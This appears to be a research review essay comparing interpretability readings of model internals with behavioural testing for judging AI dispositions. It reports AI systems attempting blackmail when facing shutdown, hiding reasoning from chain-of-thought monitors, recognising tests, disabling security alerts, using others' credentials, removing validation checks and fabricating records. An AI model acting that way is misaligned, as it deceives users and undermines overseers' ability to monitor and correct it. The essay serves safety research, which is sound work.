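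Frank reports that the edit removed the censorship in GLM-4-9B, DeepSeek-R1-7B and Phi-4-mini and left accurate answers, but the counts support this only weakly. Across 32 responses, accurate answers rose from 15 to 17 and evasive ones fell from 6 to 4. These models rarely refused the English prompts before the edit, so there was little censorship to remove.

The evidence that the model uses the concept is better for Qwen3-8B, which refused 23.6% of a broad set of political prompts before editing. Editing a sentiment, formality or random direction changed its refusal rate by at most 2.8 percentage points. The effect of editing a political direction depended heavily on which prompts it was built from. A direction built from Tiananmen prompts cut refusals on that topic from about 100% to zero, although some of the test prompts were also used to set the strength of the edit. A direction built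 from eight topics lowered refusals on the broad set only to about 18.4%. A researcher who had tried only the broader direction might have concluded that the model barely uses the concept.

### From a disposition to a rate in real use

Editing a model's hidden state can show that the model uses a representation, but it can't by itself show that the model is disposed to behave a certain way, partly because there may be no prompt that produces the edited state. A reading from the unedited model doesn't necessarily indicate what the model will do either. Fomin and colleagues' probes identified the kind of prompt much better than they predicted the model's next action. To support a claim about behaviour, someone has to find the conditions under which the behaviour occurs and observe it.

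A claim about deployment then needs two more numbers for each condition *c* that brings out the behaviour:

rate in real use = sum over *c* of (share of tasks with *c*) × (rate of the behaviour under *c*)

Suppose a model attempts blackmail in 7% of cases when it faces shutdown and has compromising information about the person responsible, and one task in 100,000 meets both conditions. The expected rate is 0.00001 × 0.07, or 0.7 attempts per million tasks. If one task in 1,000 met them, the expected rate would be 70 per million, but the hidden-state reading would be the same.

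The share of tasks in which the conditions for the behaviour arise comes from records of how people use the model, and the rate of the behaviour under those conditions comes from tests. A hidden-state reading can still help with both, by suggesting which conditions to test or by indicating that the model treats a test differently from real work. But for a rare disposition, most of the uncertainty may be about how often the conditions arise, and better interpretability would not reduce it.

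### Anthropic's case for inspecting activations

The argument for relying more on hidden states begins with the weakening of the main alternative, reading what models write while they reason. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey explains why Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from its long-term aim of fully understanding neural networks and towards work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

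Lindsey argues that it has become more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly, partly because more of a model's thinking may now take place without appearing in its text. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

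The two findings support the argument to different degrees. The Mythos result concerns an ability, and a model that can solve a problem without writing down its reasoning may still write it down most of the time. The Astra result is more directly about what a monitor can detect. Both findings make a hidden-state reading more valuable as a second source of evidence, because it could add much more when the written reasoning is incomplete, but they don't make the reading more accurate. *The Story So Far*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, discusses how training a model against a hidden-state reading can make the reading less reliable.

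Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, shares part of the same concern but is more optimistic about monitoring. According to *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a December 2026 report by the Chinese technology news site IT之家, he acknowledges that more capable models can reason more internally without showing it in the chain of thought, and says that Claude Mythos 5.1 is better than earlier models at controlling what its chain of thought contains on request. He still expects that separate monitoring models can help catch specific misconduct, such as escaping a sandbox or tampering with an evaluation, if they improve along with the models they watch.

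Kaplan reports that scores on Anthropic's automated measure of misalignment fell as the pretrained models got bigger, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. He cautions that greater evaluation awareness complicates this trend. The bigger models may be better behaved, or they may be better at recognising the tests, and we can't tell which from the scores alone.

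Lindsey's other main reason is that Claude and other AI systems have already misbehaved in serious ways, including cyberattacks on real people and systems and attempts to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. Investigators often need to know what the model was "thinking" or what in the context led it to act. Hidden states are probably most useful at present in these investigations. Investigators already know that the model acted, so a reading only has to help them choose between a few explanations, such as a deliberate exploit and a misunderstood instruction. They can then test the favoured explanation by changing the prompt.

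### OpenAI's case for measuring behaviour

Behavioural evidence can show that a model has a disposition without explaining what the model encodes. If a coding agent deletes files against instructions in 5% of tests, the tendency is real whether or not a probe can detect it. OpenAI's post on how it measures alignment also defines the problem in terms of behaviour, as how far people can trust a model to act as intended in every situation it might meet. Since nobody can test every situation, OpenAI combines three kinds of evidence.

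Fixed sets of tests cover failures that the company already knows about. For GPT-6.2, these failures include getting around explicit restrictions, misleading users about obstacles, taking destructive actions and carrying out unauthorised requests from other agents. Fixed tests make successive models easy to compare, but a newer model may detect that a test is artificial when an older model did not.

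Observations from training and real work cover a much wider range of situations than fixed tests do. In one case, a user told an agent not to send Slack messages, and the agent disabled security alerts because it thought the instruction covered monitoring notifications. A fixed test might never have included that misunderstanding. But monitors can miss misbehaviour, and a safeguard that blocks an action also hides what the model would have done next. OpenAI partly makes up for this by having several models continue the same de-identified conversations while another model simulates the tools. Inconsistent tool responses can still reveal to the models being tested that the tools are simulated.

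OpenAI uses auditor agents to look for failures that are too rare or too dangerous to wait for. The agents alter a task, observe the model's response and adapt their next attempt. They have found models using other people's credentials, removing validation checks that blocked their progress, and fabricating replacement records without telling the user. This is the most direct way to establish that a model is disposed to a suspected behaviour, because each time an agent elicits the behaviour, it also identifies the conditions that produced it. The results don't show how often the behaviour occurs in real use, since the agents deliberately search for unusual situations.

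Behavioural tests can also be wrong, sometimes in similar ways to probes. Frank screened models for political censorship with eight prompts per condition, then repeated the screen with 32. In the first screen, Moonshot's Kimi-K2 refused sensitive prompts 88 percentage points more often than comparable prompts about Western events, but in the second the gap was 9 points. Baidu's ERNIE refused the sensitive prompts 50 points less often in the first screen and 74 points more often in the second. A test can also measure the wrong thing. For example, counting refusals doesn't detect censorship in a model that answers every question with propaganda.

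OpenAI's post argues for behavioural evidence but does not argue against reading internals, since it never discusses activations. According to the newsletter post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the company signed agreements with four independent assessors in November 2026. One of them, Goodfire, will analyse model internals, mainly to monitor and debug training runs. Another, Apollo Research, will assess whether training encouraged models to subvert safeguards, whether strong tests bring out subversion, whether models have attempted it in internal use, and whether the reasoning behind it would be detectable.

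### Google DeepMind's test of usefulness

Not all researchers who work with model internals think hidden states should have priority. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda, Josh Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind recommend starting with the simplest method that might work, such as prompting, reading the chain of thought, steering or a probe, and developing something more complex only after simple methods have failed. They also recommend judging a method by its success on a concrete task, such as discovering a model organism's hidden goal.

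They came to this view after spending much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, measuring progress by how accurately the learned dictionary of directions rebuilt the activations. They expected classifiers built on these directions to work better on unfamiliar data, but this turned out to be mostly false. They still consider sparse autoencoders useful for discovering things nobody thought to look for. When researchers already know what they want to study, they think a purpose-built dataset is more useful.

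Nanda and colleagues' main example of success is Anthropic's audit of Sonnet 4.5, which they describe as interpretability researchers repairing a broken evaluation. The model's rate of misalignment on existing tests had unexpectedly dropped to 0%, and the auditors found that it had become much better at recognising tests. When they steered it away from recognising them, the rate rose to roughly 8%. The best steering vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better.

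The steering gave the auditors good reason not to trust the 0%. But the 8% describes an edited model on artificial tests, so it isn't an estimate of how often Sonnet 4.5 misbehaves in real use. Nanda and colleagues say that a core problem with such work is verifying that a change in behaviour comes from removing the model's awareness of being tested and is not a side effect of the edit.

They advise researchers to test an explanation of a behaviour by predicting something that could turn out to be false, such as which small change to the prompt will stop a model from acting deceptively. If J-lens readings suggest that a coding agent cheats because it expects nobody to check its work, the researcher can state in the prompt that someone will. A drop in cheating would support a claim about how the unedited model tends to behave, because the test doesn't involve unnatural activations. The evidence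 would be even stronger if the readings had led the researcher to a change that a careful reader of the transcripts would not have tried.

Nanda is more doubtful that hidden states can show a model to be safe. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* (2026) describes his reply to an essay by Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, who examined a random sample of 500 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early OpenAI model. Cammarata thinks about 70% of them have just one main meaning, whereas in 2023 he could interpret only 1.7% of the model's neurons. Nanda replied that it will be hard to guarantee a complete picture. A neuron that responds to pointed objects could be part of a dangerous plan when active together with one that represents socks. Ruling out a harmful representation therefore requires understanding combinations of neurons as well, although a single successful reading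 is enough to find one.

### An auditing contest

In 2025, Marks and colleagues ran a contest that is the best-known attempt to find out what access to a model's internals adds. Four teams investigated a model without knowing its objective. It was the model trained to exploit the biases of reward models, for which the J-lens later listed "reward" on arithmetic. Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective, using a mix of sparse autoencoders, behavioural tests and searches of the training data. The fourth team had neither the weights nor the training data, could only send prompts to the model, and did not find the objective.

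The result suggests that access matters, but it doesn't show how much the hidden states contributed, because the successful teams also had the training data. There were also only four teams, so if exactly one was going to fail regardless of access, there was a one in four chance that it would be the team with the least access.

Some teams in the contest could search the training data, and a team that finds a document there about reward-model biases can work out the model's objective without reading any activations. The contest therefore only partly fits Nanda and colleagues' description of it as fundamentally a test of whether people can understand what goes on inside a model.

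The later benchmark by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues comes closer to separating the two kinds of access. Activation descriptions helped automated auditors that had no access to training data, though most of their attempts still failed. The descriptions added nothing when the auditors could search the pretraining data.

### A hidden instruction in ordinary answers

To estimate fairly what hidden states add, researchers also need to know how much evidence the outputs contain. They usually call an output ordinary when a person or a language model has read it and noticed nothing. *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions That Prompted Classifiers Miss* (Amram, 2026) shows that such readers can miss a lot.

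Amram used a hidden system prompt, instructions placed before the user's message, to tell the open model Olmo 3 7B that it secretly wanted to harm the user. The prompt added that this situation offered no opportunity for harm, so the model should act helpful, harmless and honest. The model then gave short answers to 300 everyday dilemmas, such as what to do about receiving too much change in a shop. Filters removed any answer that contained words such as "harm" or "secret", or that a language model could distinguish from an ordinary assistant's reply.

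To analyse the answers, Amram used the base model, which is the version of Olmo before its training as an assistant. A base model assigns a probability to any text by multiplying the probabilities of its successive tokens. Amram put one of two descriptions before each question. Description A said that the assistant secretly wants to harm the user, and description B only that it reads each message and replies. The score for an answer *x* is the difference between the two log-probabilities:

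score(x) = log P(x | A, question) − log P(x | B, question)

A score of 0.7 means the answer is about twice as likely under A as under B, since e^0.7 is about 2. A single answer is weak evidence, so Amram added up the scores of 30 answers. The totals distinguished the secretly harmful model from one without the hidden prompt with an AUC of 0.94. GPT-4.1, given the same answers and both system prompts, had an AUC of 0.48, and the Olmo model that had written the answers had an AUC of 0.36.

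Adding up scores makes a large difference because, over *k* answers, the distance between the two models' average totals grows in proportion to *k*, while the spread of the totals grows only with √*k*. A person who reads answers one at a time has no comparable way to combine weak evidence. In another test, Amram compared number sequences from a model told to love owls with sequences from one told to love trains. One sequence gave an AUC of 0.62. Thirty gave 0.96, close to the value of about 0.95 expected if the scores are independent and normally distributed.

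Some of the signal may come from the mere presence of a system prompt. When description A said only that the assistant had a hidden intention and no chance to act on it, the method separated the secretly harmful model from the ordinary one with an AUC of 0.95. But it also perfectly separated the ordinary model from one that openly loved owls and had no hidden intention. The method distinguished a model that secretly wished to harm the user from one that secretly wished to become their closest friend with an AUC of 0.88. This result is more convincing because both models had similar hidden prompts.

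The method needs only text from the suspect model, so an outside evaluator could use it with any open base model, even one the suspect wasn't built on. For example, the base model of Qwen2.5 scored Olmo's answers with an AUC of 0.82. The evaluator does need a list of candidate intentions. Given 30 answers and six possible prompts, the Olmo base model picked the right prompt 56% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing.

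A goal trained into a model may also be much harder to find than one given in a prompt. Amram cites work by Lamerton and Roger (2026), in which audits without access to internals largely failed to uncover a narrow secret loyalty that a model had acquired through fine-tuning. Amram's own experiments used only models with 7 billion weights and only intentions supplied in a prompt. New models fine-tuned on the secretly harmful answers still carried the signal when they had no system prompt, which is some evidence that it can survive training.

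The base model detected a trace of the secretly harmful model's hidden instruction, but the instruction made no detectable difference to how harmfully that model behaved in these tests. When given an opportunity to do harm, it was rated harmful by a judge in 5.8% of 120 samples, no more often than the model without the hidden prompt. Outputs, like activations, can therefore contain evidence of an intention without showing that the model tends to act on it.

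Amram's result raises the standard for hidden-state methods. A probe that identifies a secretly harmful model from ordinary-looking answers may be detecting a pattern in the wording that a base model can find without the suspect model's activations. To check, a researcher can score the same answers with a base model and attribute to the hidden states only what the probe detects beyond what the base model finds.
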